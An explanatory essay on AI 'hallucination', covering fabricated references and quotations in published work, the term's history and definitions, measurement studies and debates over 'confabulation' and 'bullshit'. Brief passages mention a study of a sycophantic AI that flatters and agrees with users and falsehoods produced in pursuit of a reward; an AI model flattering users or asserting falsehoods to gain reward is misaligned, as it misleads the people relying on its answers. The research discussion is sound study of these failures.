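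The suspect references had plausible titles and authors, but their identifiers, the codes that link to a paper's page online, belonged to unrelated papers. A reader who clicked on one would reach a real article and might not notice that it was the wrong one. A program that checked only whether the link worked would also miss the error.

The researchers point out that an audit of published papers cannot show which models made up the references or how often they do so. It also misses cases where a model declined to give a reference or an author caught a fake one before submitting the paper. So they also asked 26 models for references directly.

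A missing source also doesn't prove that a model invented it. *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), published in *Cureus* in September 2026, withdrew a review of research on small language models in healthcare. The journal could not match 25 of the 35 studies the review supposedly covered to any published source, and the authors could not identify them either. All 25 were labelled "[Placeholder]". A chatbot might have filled in the details, but people also use that word for gaps they intend to fill later. The authors accepted the findings but wanted to correct the article rather than retract it.

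Another journal withdrew a study of language and brain disease partly because a significant number of its references did not exist, according to the notice *RETRACTED* (Iacono and Feltis, 2026). The evidence that authors use AI for writing is much stronger than the evidence about where particular references came from. By one estimate quoted in the study of 26 models, 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of help from a language model. Because these signs are so common, finding them in a paper is weak evidence that a model made up its references.

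### Quotations that nobody said

In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article about a rogue AI agent because the article attributed AI-generated quotations to a person who had never said them. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called this a serious failure of its standards and reported that a review of recent work had found no other instances. The reporter, who specialised in AI, lost his job over the incident, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

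Three months later, Steven Rosenbaum admitted that his book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI reshapes reality, contained made-up and misattributed quotations. The New York Times (2026) had found them when it reviewed parts of the book. Dupré's *Book About AI’s Effects on the “Future of Truth”* reports more than half a dozen. Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026) reports that they included words attributed to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett.

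One person quoted in the book told the newspaper that the words might be acceptable as a description of their work "without the quotation marks", but that they had never, to their knowledge, used the phrase. This is a typical error in text prediction. A model that has seen much of someone's writing can produce a sentence that fits their views and would be a fair paraphrase, but putting it in quotation marks makes a false claim about what they said.

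The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, names ChatGPT and Claude as the tools. Both could search the web by 2025, but that does not show that either ran a search before producing the quotations. A search might have found the quoted person's real words, or a page about their ideas from which the model could have composed a new quotation.

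Rosenbaum said he was working with editors to correct future editions, and that he had written the book to warn about AI-assisted research. The newspaper checked only parts of the book, so it may contain more false quotations than the newspaper found.

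## How the word "hallucination" is used and understood: history, surveys and experiments

In computing, "hallucination" first described something engineers wanted. Lawyers now use it for court cases that never existed, auditors use it for claims that a cited page does not support, and in one OpenAI benchmark it apparently means a model's false claims about its own abilities.

### From sharper faces to false statements

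In 1999, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method for enlarging small, blurred photographs of faces, such as those from surveillance cameras. Their program had learned from other photographs what faces usually look like and filled in detail that the camera had not recorded. The enlarged picture had up to 64 times as many pixels as the original, and Baker and Kanade called the extra ones "hallucinated". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* credits them with the first use of the term in computer vision, but Eric Mjolsness had used it in a 1986 doctoral thesis. In computer vision the term had a favourable sense and also covered filling gaps in images and generating new ones.

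The extra pixels were guesses, so a sharpened face could look convincing and still differ from the real one, much as an invented check-in rule can sound right. The difference did little harm if the aim was a clearer picture, but it would matter to anyone trying to identify a suspect.

When researchers applied the word to text, it came to mean a fault. In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy wrote that a small network had hallucinated a link to a page that did not exist. Researchers in machine translation then adopted the word for a more drastic failure. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this sense to a 2019 paper by Katherine Lee and colleagues, who found that a small change to a sentence could make its translation lose all connection with the original. For example, adding a stray word to "The last ferry leaves at 17:40" might produce a fluent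 sentence about a football match. People who need a translation usually don't read both languages, so they may miss an error that would be obvious to someone who does.

Research on summaries widened the term. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues applied it to any detail that the original document did not support, including true ones such as the correct year of London's mayoral election. Their distinction between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which add something that is not in it, became standard. The 2022 survey defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". According to Liu and colleagues, many later papers stretched "source" to include databases and general knowledge of the world. Under this broader definition, a chatbot could hallucinate without being given a document.

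The sense of "hallucination" that most people now know predates ChatGPT. In July 2021, Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". BlenderBot 2 could search the internet, so this sense has covered search-connected models from early on. News organisations took up the word after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI definition in 2023.

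Many researchers nevertheless kept the older meaning. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination in generated text, published between 2019 and 2024. Comparing the text with its source was by far the most common method. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and 11 did not make clear what the annotators compared the text with. Forty-nine of the evaluations date from 2023 or 2024, when the newer sense was already in the dictionary.

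The choice of tasks explains part of this. Nearly half the evaluations were of summaries, which are naturally checked against the document being summarized, and only six were of question answering, where the standards varied most. But readers could not always tell which sense of "hallucination" a study had used, because five papers gave no definition. In addition, 27 of the 64 evaluations did not report how often the annotators agreed.

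Web search makes the older sense of "hallucination" relevant to chatbots again. A model that answers from its training alone has no document to misrepresent, so a checker can only compare its answer with the facts. When the model has search results in its context, the checker can also compare the answer with those pages, and an answer can pass one check and fail the other. A news report could therefore give two different hallucination rates for Google's AI Overviews, one from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's check against the cited pages and another from Oumi's check against the facts.

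### Definitions in use now

OpenAI defines hallucinations for general readers as plausible but false statements generated by language models. This definition does not mention sources, so it covers an exact copy of the July blog's incorrect 19:15 but not a correct crossing time that no page in the context supports.

In its 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the problem "confabulation" and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for it. The term covers false content that a system presents with confidence, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same context. It therefore includes both the newer and older senses of "hallucination", and a retrieved page would presumably count as "other input".

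In a proposal first posted in December 2025, Liu and colleagues try to fit all these senses into a single definition. They begin with an example in which a model reads a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the answer is true.

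Under the proposal, anyone who reports a hallucination must first specify three things:

- a reference world model, which sets out what counts as true and may be a document, a database or the rules of a game;
- a view function, which determines how much of that world the language model can see;
- a conflict policy, which determines which source prevails when two disagree.

With these in place, each claim c in an answer to the input x is true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if

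T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c

where T is the function that assigns the three labels under the chosen reference and policy.

In one of their examples, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The retrieved page describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. If the policy is that retrieved pages override the user's question, the claim about the capital is false, so the answer contains a hallucination. The population claim is only unknown, because the page gives no population figure.

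The next table applies three of the definitions to the ferry example, supposing that the company has no check-in rule.

| Statement | Unfaithful to the page? | Plausible but false? | False, with the page as the reference world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last Sunday ferry leaves at 19:15 (copied from the July blog) | No | Yes | No |
| The last Sunday ferry leaves at 18:20 (misread from the winter timetable) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
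| The crossing takes 35 minutes (true, but not in the timetable) | Yes | No | No |
| Foot passengers should check in 20 minutes early (invented) | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reference is the ferry company's actual service instead of the page, the last column matches the one before it. The proposal is useful because it makes researchers state which reference they are using, but it does not fully cover the older sense of "hallucination". With the page as the reference, the crossing time and the check-in rule are both "unknown", and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. Unsupported additions like these were a large part of what Maynez and colleagues found in summaries. To count them, an evaluator would have to add a rule that anything absent from the source is false.

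The definition also covers reasoning errors. *HalluWorld*, a benchmark that applies it, tests models on questions about small simulated worlds whose exact state a program tracks. In grid worlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions wrong when the answer was directly in view, and 25.3% wrong when it had to work out causes and effects in levels with hazards such as fire and flood. The benchmark reports both as hallucination rates. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors in HalluHard, so they would presumably leave out most of the second group.

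### What researchers count as a hallucination

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, checked how researchers use the word. They collected 91 papers on text-generating models, all with "hallucination" in the title and all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35% of the papers, the word meant a confident or plausible error. In 40% it meant any factual error, however tentatively the model expressed it. In 21% it meant text unfaithful to a source, and in 4% it meant text that contradicts itself.

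Kim and colleagues argue for the first definition. They want researchers to count "I don't know", and answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 19:15", as expressed uncertainty, not hallucinations. A hedge gives readers a reason to check the answer. There is some experimental support for this. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often.

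The audit found that only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out papers that define hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source, and several of those draw the distinction, according to the audit's own list.

The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about its hypotheses. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Nineteen thought it important to distinguish a model that lacks the relevant knowledge from one that has it but misapplies it. The sample is small for such a large field, but the gap between 23 and four is hard to attribute to chance.

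#### The rephrasing test

To separate missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge, Kim and colleagues propose asking the same question in other ways. They reword it without adding hints, vary the instructions that come with it, and change the settings that control how randomly the software picks each token. A question that the model first fails to answer correctly then gets one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if at least one of the variations produces the right answer;
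- expressed uncertainty, if none does but the model admits at least once that it is unsure;
- confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none is hedged.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a model with a semantic illusion can give the right answer but fails to under one wording.

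Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly than others do. Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues borrow the idea of a gap but apply the word only to errors that persist through every rewording of the question, which they take as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it. NIST's definition doesn't require errors to persist. If a model confidently gives the wrong ferry time but corrects itself when the question is reworded, NIST would call the first answer a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

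They ran the test on two small models without a search engine, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions and SimpleQA. The labels settled after about ten rewordings. The table shows how the questions the models got wrong were divided, first when all the instructions only asked for an answer, and then with one more instruction that invited the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain.

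| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an invitation to admit uncertainty | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Adding a single instruction eliminated almost nine-tenths of the confabulations, which suggests that even small models can often recognise gaps in their knowledge if the prompt allows them to say so. But the rules label each question rather than each answer, so the label may not match what a user was told. If a model confidently answers "19:15" to the original question and admits to being unsure only under the extra instruction, the rules label the question expressed uncertainty, which does not count as a hallucination, even though the original answer was a confident falsehood. If the model instead first replies "I don't know" and a rewording produces "17:40", the rules label the question a semantic illusion,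 which counts as a hallucination, even though the model never stated anything false.

"Accessible knowledge" is also a generous description of some semantic illusions, because one correct answer among all the variations is enough for the label. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered about 17% of 30 rewordings correctly (about five) and Llama about 13% (about four). Someone who asked once would usually get a wrong answer, and on questions with few plausible answers, some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses.

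#### Which errors the remedies correct

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels.

Seven of the detectors estimate the model's uncertainty and, in many cases, give each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. Under the answer-only instructions, their average score was highest for expressed uncertainty (0.61), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). A detector can therefore do well in a test that counts every wrong or missing answer as a hallucination, yet be less useful for detecting the confident errors that readers are least likely to notice. Once the extra instruction had removed most of the confabulations, the detectors missed half of those that remained. This figure is uncertain because the detectors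 differed widely and the remaining confabulations made up only 4% of the wrongly answered questions.

Correction was even more uneven. The same seven methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected more of the confabulations they flagged, but still only about 20%. They did not flag every confabulation, so their correction rate across all confabulations was lower.

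Only three of the 14 methods supplied outside knowledge, and none was a current chatbot searching the live web, so the results don't show that web search can fix only a fifth of persistent errors. One of the three, DRAG, passes evidence from a large model to a small one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact, and earlier experiments are consistent with this. When Hu and colleagues gave models the profiles of both scientists in a question, nearly all the errors disappeared. GPT-5-thinking with search answers about 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly.

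The paper recommends that researchers try rewording a question before they add outside knowledge, because rewording can take fewer resources. That makes sense for old facts, but rewording can't retrieve a winter timetable that the ferry company published after the model's training ended. To apply the test to a model with web search, researchers would also have to keep the retrieved pages fixed. Otherwise, a new wording could lead to a new query and different pages, and they couldn't tell whether the wording or the search had corrected the answer.

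Researchers also disagree about the name. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The survey measured specialists' preferences, which may have little to do with how other people understand the words.

### What readers make of the word

Critics of "hallucination" often argue that the word misleads the public. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that misleading terms make people more likely to misunderstand a technology, and that "hallucination" may lead people to treat chatbots as human. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people the same account of a mistake and changing only the word used for it.

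*GAI hallucinations and user dependence* (Liu, Jiang and Pang, 2026) comes closest. The researchers showed 546 people, most of them students, the same exchange with a chatbot about the approval of a Chinese standard for quantum encryption. They chose this topic because few people know anything about it. One group read that experts had verified that the answer was accurate. The other read that the answer contained "false or fabricated information" and was hallucinated output.

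On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.50 in the first group and 4.43 in the second. The second group also felt less able to control the chatbot's errors (3.71 versus 4.67) and more frustrated (4.25 versus 2.51). The word "hallucinated" may not have caused any of these large differences. The two groups had received opposite information about whether the answer was true, and people naturally trust an answer less after learning that it is false. The notice also used "false", "fabricated" and "hallucinated" together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. No group saw the exchange without a label, so it is also unclear how much of the gap came from the experts' endorsement.

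#### Human-like descriptions

A broader version of the critics' claim is that describing software in human terms makes people trust it too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems or two kinds of drone, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human-like language and one without it. The human-like descriptions presented the product as something that thinks, acts independently, has biological parts such as neurons, or communicates. For each pair, participants read the human-like description of one product and the plain description of the other, then chose which product to trust.

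Across two rounds, people asked which product they would trust for their own use chose the human-like version 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. The result was almost the same when the question was which product would work better for its users in general. Neither result differed significantly from the even split expected if the wording made no difference.

The results varied somewhat by product. Human-like wording did somewhat better for recommendation systems and personal assistants, while in the first round people preferred the plain descriptions of drones. With so many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance. The overall result is more credible because it went against the researchers' inclinations. They wrote in their paper that there are many good arguments against describing software in human terms and few in favour.

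The result weakens the assumption that any human-sounding word will make people trust a system more, but it does not settle the question about "hallucination". Participants read brief pitches for imaginary products, not accounts of a product's mistakes. Inie and colleagues also did not measure whom people blame or whether they think a chatbot perceives things, and a word could affect either without changing trust.

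#### Learning that chatbots make things up

For some people, learning that chatbots invent facts may matter more than what it is called. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% said they had lost a little trust, and 31% said they had lost a significant amount. Some of the 31% had not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

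Others said their trust varied with the task. One participant said they would never rely on ChatGPT for important and complex questions, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Such people already expect errors, so renaming the errors might change little. However, these are self-reports, and they may not match what the same people do when a chatbot gives them an answer.

#### Whether search results help people spot false answers

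*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people could judge particular answers. The 560 participants, all in the United States, each rated the accuracy of nine answers by language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the answers were true, three contained a "minor hallucination" and three a "major" one. The researchers had produced the false answers by instructing GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write them, so the paper uses "hallucination" in yet another sense, for falsehoods written on request rather than mistakes.

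One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search, using either a query that the researchers had typed in or one that the participants wrote. The table shows the average ratings.

| Group | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
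| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers, whether they or the system ran the search. Only people who searched for themselves also rated true answers higher. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer in both groups, so the quality of the results does not seem to explain this difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when a system supplies it to support its own answer.

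Without search results, the average ratings of true answers and minor falsehoods differed by only 0.32 points. The difference was 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Yet people in both search groups still rated minor falsehoods at about 3.4, on the "accurate" side of the scale's midpoint, though they usually had the correct answer in front of them. A good source evidently doesn't ensure that readers notice a small discrepancy, such as a ferry time from the wrong column.

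The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Participants in the third group had to upload a screenshot of their search, but users of real products seldom open the links. The search results also came from Google, independently of the model's answer. A chatbot cites pages it selected itself, so if it copied 19:15 from the July blog, a user who opened the link would find the same wrong time.

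Companies may have little reason to encourage checking. Participants who saw search results gave the model a lower overall rating, about 3.3 out of 5, than those who didn't, who gave it 3.55. The researchers attribute this partly to the errors people discovered and partly to the extra effort.

### How to test the word itself

A direct test would show every participant the same exchange. A user asks for the time of the last Sunday ferry, the chatbot answers "19:15", and a notice gives the correct time, 17:40. Participants would be randomly assigned to read a notice that described the mistake as "a hallucination", "an error", "a fabrication" or "a confabulation". Every group would learn the correct time, so any difference between the groups would come from the word.

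The questions afterwards should cover each of the harms that critics have in mind. Participants could divide the blame among the chatbot, its developer, the ferry company and the user, and explain in their own words what went wrong. They could also rate how far they think the chatbot perceives things, intends to deceive or knows when it is wrong. Half of each group could learn that the chatbot had copied an old blog, and the other half that it had misread the current timetable. If people who read "hallucination" more often overlooked the blog and thought that the chatbot had made up the time, the word would be misleading them about the cause.

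A test of the word "hallucination" should measure what people do as well as what they think. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings about an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with its users. Among 2,610 people, the warnings that mentioned this tendency reduced trust in the system and made it seem less objective, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. A test of "hallucination" should end by giving people a new answer with a working link and recording whether they open the link before they act. Some of the new answers should be true and others false, to show whether the word helps people spot errors or just makes them doubt everything.

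The experiment would need to be large. In the study of warnings, the significant effects on opinion were between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and changing a single word might do even less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, that is about 700 per group, or 2,800 for the four words. Liu, Jiang and Pang had 273 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.24.

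Researchers should also ask participants, at the end, whether they had met "hallucination" in this sense before. Someone who has read it in the news for years may take it to mean "AI mistake", just as few people think of an animal when they use a computer mouse. Someone new to it may imagine a machine that sees things. If the word misled only the second group, it would mislead fewer people as the usage spread, whereas "confabulation" would be unfamiliar to far more people.

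## Arguments over the word and its proposed replacements

No experiment has isolated the effect of the word "hallucination" on readers, so its critics argue mainly from its medical meaning and from how language models work. Some would replace it with another psychiatric term and others with a philosophical one, but those terms have critics too.

### Objections to "hallucination"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room, but language models have no senses. The biologists Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023), in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, add that hallucinations can lead people to false beliefs, while a language model has no beliefs in the conventional sense. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, think the word would be wrong even for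 a machine that could perceive, because people hallucinate while perceiving, whereas a chatbot's answer is language production, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action.

Search gives a model something loosely like perception, because retrieved pages enter its context before it answers. But the errors it makes with those pages don't look much like hallucinations. When a model misreads a timetable and takes 18:20 from the weekday column, that time is on the page. The error is closer to an illusion, like mistaking a coat on a hook for a burglar, than to a hallucination.

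The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, object that the word makes a falsehood look like a lapse in an ability that normally works. Their example in Scientific American is Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him when his eyesight, which almost always shows him what is really there, fails. In their view a chatbot has no such ability, because it produces humanlike text in the same way whether or not the text is true. Calling only the false answers hallucinations suggests that the true ones are produced in a better way.

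Bergstrom and Ogbunu make a similar point about ChatGPT's answer that the population of Mars is 2.5 billion. They think ChatGPT was working as designed, since its design leads it to guess when the training data runs out. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* objects to the word for nearly the opposite reason, that it obscures a technical flaw. Which description is right depends on what the system is for. The mathematical theory supports Bergstrom and Ogbunu for a model fresh from pretraining, since a good predictor of text will produce such errors. But if a company offers a product for answering questions, a false population figure is a failure whatever its cause.

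Other critics object on behalf of patients. Østergaard and Nielbo, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, called the word a "highly stigmatizing metaphor" in 2023. Hallucinations are a symptom of schizophrenia, can occur in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, and are common in bereavement. In an exchange of letters covered by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Brender agreed that the word is stigmatizing and "should be abandoned". This objection applies even if every reader knows what an AI hallucination is, because the phrase still uses a symptom of illness as a name for unreliable software.

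The Glasgow philosophers also worry that people who attribute agency to a program may overlook the responsibility of its programmers and users. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive for using the word. They point out that OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that "hallucination" may make people think of the model as human, and then went on using it, but they offer no evidence of the motive. The court cases count against a strong version of the objection about blame, because judges have fined lawyers over "AI hallucinations" and had no difficulty finding a human to hold responsible. But those judges were dealing with the people who used the tools. The word could still draw attention away from developers' decisions, such as how to score a guess against an "I don't know".

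### The case for keeping it

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) want to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", but in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* they acknowledge that "hallucination" is commonly understood and conveys that the model creates something. Keeping the word also helps people find the research, most of which they would miss if they searched under another name.

Defenders of "hallucination" can also argue that words take on new meanings. AI researchers borrowed "neuron" from brain science, and people who know that an artificial neuron is a unit in a network don't expect a living cell. On this view, "hallucination" misleads only people who haven't yet learned its technical meaning.

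Pantsar and Fabry give four replies to what they call the "mere language use" objection, that the choice of metaphor is trivial. First, writers who prefer one metaphor criticise the others, which suggests that they don't regard the choice as trivial. Second, metaphors shape how people understand a new subject, so a bad one can hide what matters. Third, some readers may take the words literally. Most people realise that a thermostat has no desires, but they may be less sure about a chatbot. Finally, people who get used to describing machines in human terms may lose sight of how machines differ from humans.

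The first reply shows only that the people arguing over the word care about it. The third is the most serious, but it is a prediction about readers. Inie and colleagues' experiment on human-like descriptions measured trust and did not test whether people take such words literally.

The term is also less settled than its defenders suppose. Kim and colleagues found four different meanings in 91 conference papers, and *'AI lost the prompt!'* (Ariso and Bannister, 2025) refers to hundreds of published definitions and classifications. A familiar word with several technical meanings can cause more confusion than an unfamiliar one, because readers don't realise they need to look up the definition. Researchers can state which sense they mean, as Liu and colleagues propose, but a newspaper headline has no room for this.

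A defender of the word "hallucination" might appeal to its everyday sense, in which hallucinating just means coming up with things that aren't there. Pantsar and Fabry reply that everyday concepts vary between people and cultures. The studies they cite are about other words, including "pain" and "lying", so they are inferring that "hallucination" varies too.

### The view that all output is hallucination

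A more radical view is that everything a language model writes is a hallucination and much of it happens to be true. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) makes most of this argument, though it prefers the word "bullshit". A model produces true and false sentences by the same process. A person calls a sentence a hallucination only after comparing it with the facts, so the label records a human judgement about the output and not a separate event in the machine. The *Primer* concludes that nobody can meaningfully separate one output from another, because "there is no algorithm for truth".

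The view usefully corrects the idea that the system normally looks up facts and occasionally breaks down. But true and false answers can sometimes be told apart even though the same process produces both. A thermometer works the same way in the shade as in direct sunlight, which makes it read too high, and people can still learn when to distrust it. In the SimpleQA experiment, asking a model the same question twice exposed many of its errors, and probes detected many invented facts about unfamiliar people. Tests like these can catch some kinds of falsehood, although there is no general algorithm for truth.

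Calling every answer a hallucination also has a practical drawback, because people would then need another word for the answers that need correcting.

### Confabulation

Smith and colleagues argue that "confabulation" describes language models better than "hallucination" does. In the clinical sense, a patient who confabulates may describe a trip that never happened and believe it did. They say a model also puts together an account, using learned patterns and influenced by the context, so it is "making things up" rather than seeing anything.

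Pantsar and Fabry quote two other writers on the analogy with confabulation. Edwards, in a 2023 Ars Technica article, points out that plausible words fill a gap in memory. The psychologist Henriques notes that people often confabulate to meet the expectations of a social role. A chatbot's role is to answer, and most tests of chatbots give no credit for declining to.

The findings on half-familiar names fit well with the idea that confabulation fills a gap in memory. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people, it recognised his name but lacked a correct title, so it supplied a likely one. The clinical concept also requires that the speaker be unaware of the falsehood, and that part fits less well. In Kim and colleagues' tests, most of the errors they called confabulations disappeared when the prompt invited the model to express uncertainty, so the models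 evidently had some usable information about the limits of their knowledge.

Pantsar and Fabry reject "confabulation" on other grounds. Clinicians and philosophers disagree about what it is, and the term now also covers young children and healthy adults explaining their choices. Restricting it to memory would make it clearer, but confabulating a memory means seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and chatbots have no such past. People also confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, a purpose that a chatbot's errors don't serve.

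Someone could accept all this and still find "confabulation" useful. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) says that the likeness is in observable behaviour, such as filling gaps and seeking coherence, and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. In that limited sense, the word describes a pattern in the output without explaining its cause.

Smith and colleagues extend the confabulation analogy to the anatomy of the brain. Because confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere, they compare a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right, and human oversight to the missing right hemisphere. They expect the brain's structure to guide the design of future systems. But nothing in a transformer corresponds to the two hemispheres, and human checking is useful whether or not it resembles one of them.

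The objection about stigma also applies to "confabulation", which Smith and colleagues associate with conditions including dementia, schizophrenia and traumatic brain injury. Bergstrom and Ogbunu consider "confabulation" a better word than "hallucination", but say that both refer to something going wrong in a mind, whereas a chatbot's guesses follow from its design.

#### Two technical meanings that conflict

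Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly, without reference to patients. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the mutated protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names a different mutation, G12D. The definition excludes consistent errors learned from wrong training data, falsehoods in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. The usage has spread to later technical work, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

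Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite way, only for questions that a model gets wrong every time. They would call the sotorasib case a semantic illusion. Suppose a chatbot without search answers the ferry question ten times, giving the correct time, 17:40, twice and various wrong times otherwise. The wrong times are confabulations under the first definition but not under Kim and colleagues'. If the chatbot confidently gives 19:15 every time because its training data was full of summer timetables, that answer is a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' definition. A writer who switches from "hallucination" to "confabulation" for precision therefore still has to say which definition they mean.

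### Bullshit

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt turned "bullshit" into a technical term in an essay of 1986. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. A bullshitter, such as a student bluffing through a seminar, doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. Wyatt, in *Output first*, reduces Frankfurt's account to two conditions:

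- the speaker asserts something while indifferent to whether it is true;
- the speaker intends to hide that indifference from the audience.

A bullshit statement can be true. Frankfurt considered bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because a liar at least takes the truth into account.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2023. They answered the objection that a program has no intentions by saying that the intentions can be those of its makers. On their account, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care that its output is true or logically consistent.

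The Glasgow philosophers developed the idea in a 2024 article, "ChatGPT is bullshit". They distinguished hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which is not. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't be trying to mislead anyone, but it still produces sentences that look like claims about the world, regardless of whether they are true. They concluded that its output is at least soft bullshit, so even its correct answers count as bullshit.

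"ChatGPT is bullshit" also suggests there is a case for hard bullshit, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Taking this stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. Developers built ChatGPT to resemble a normal conversation partner. Someone taking the intentional stance could therefore describe it as trying to pass for a being with beliefs and intentions, which would mislead users about what they are reading.

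#### Whether a program can be indifferent

"Indifference" usually describes someone who could have cared. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* argues that a model can't disregard the truth because it can't consider it, and *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's concept is misapplied to something that isn't an agent. The definition of soft bullshit also omits a condition that Frankfurt treated as essential. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that bullshitters need not deceive us about the facts but must try to deceive us about what they are up to.

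Pantsar and Fabry argue that ChatGPT produces neither soft nor hard bullshit. Even the definition of soft bullshit mentions an agenda, and they think ChatGPT has none. They reject the label of hard bullshit because describing a program as if it had intentions does not give it any. They also argue that appealing to the developers' intentions changes the subject from the chatbot's mistakes to its makers. Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive anyone about what ChatGPT is.

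*The Polite Liar* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by attributing the indifference to the training. It treats bullshit as a way of producing statements. On this view, a process produces bullshit if it is rewarded for appearing convincing, whether or not its statements are accurate, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter".

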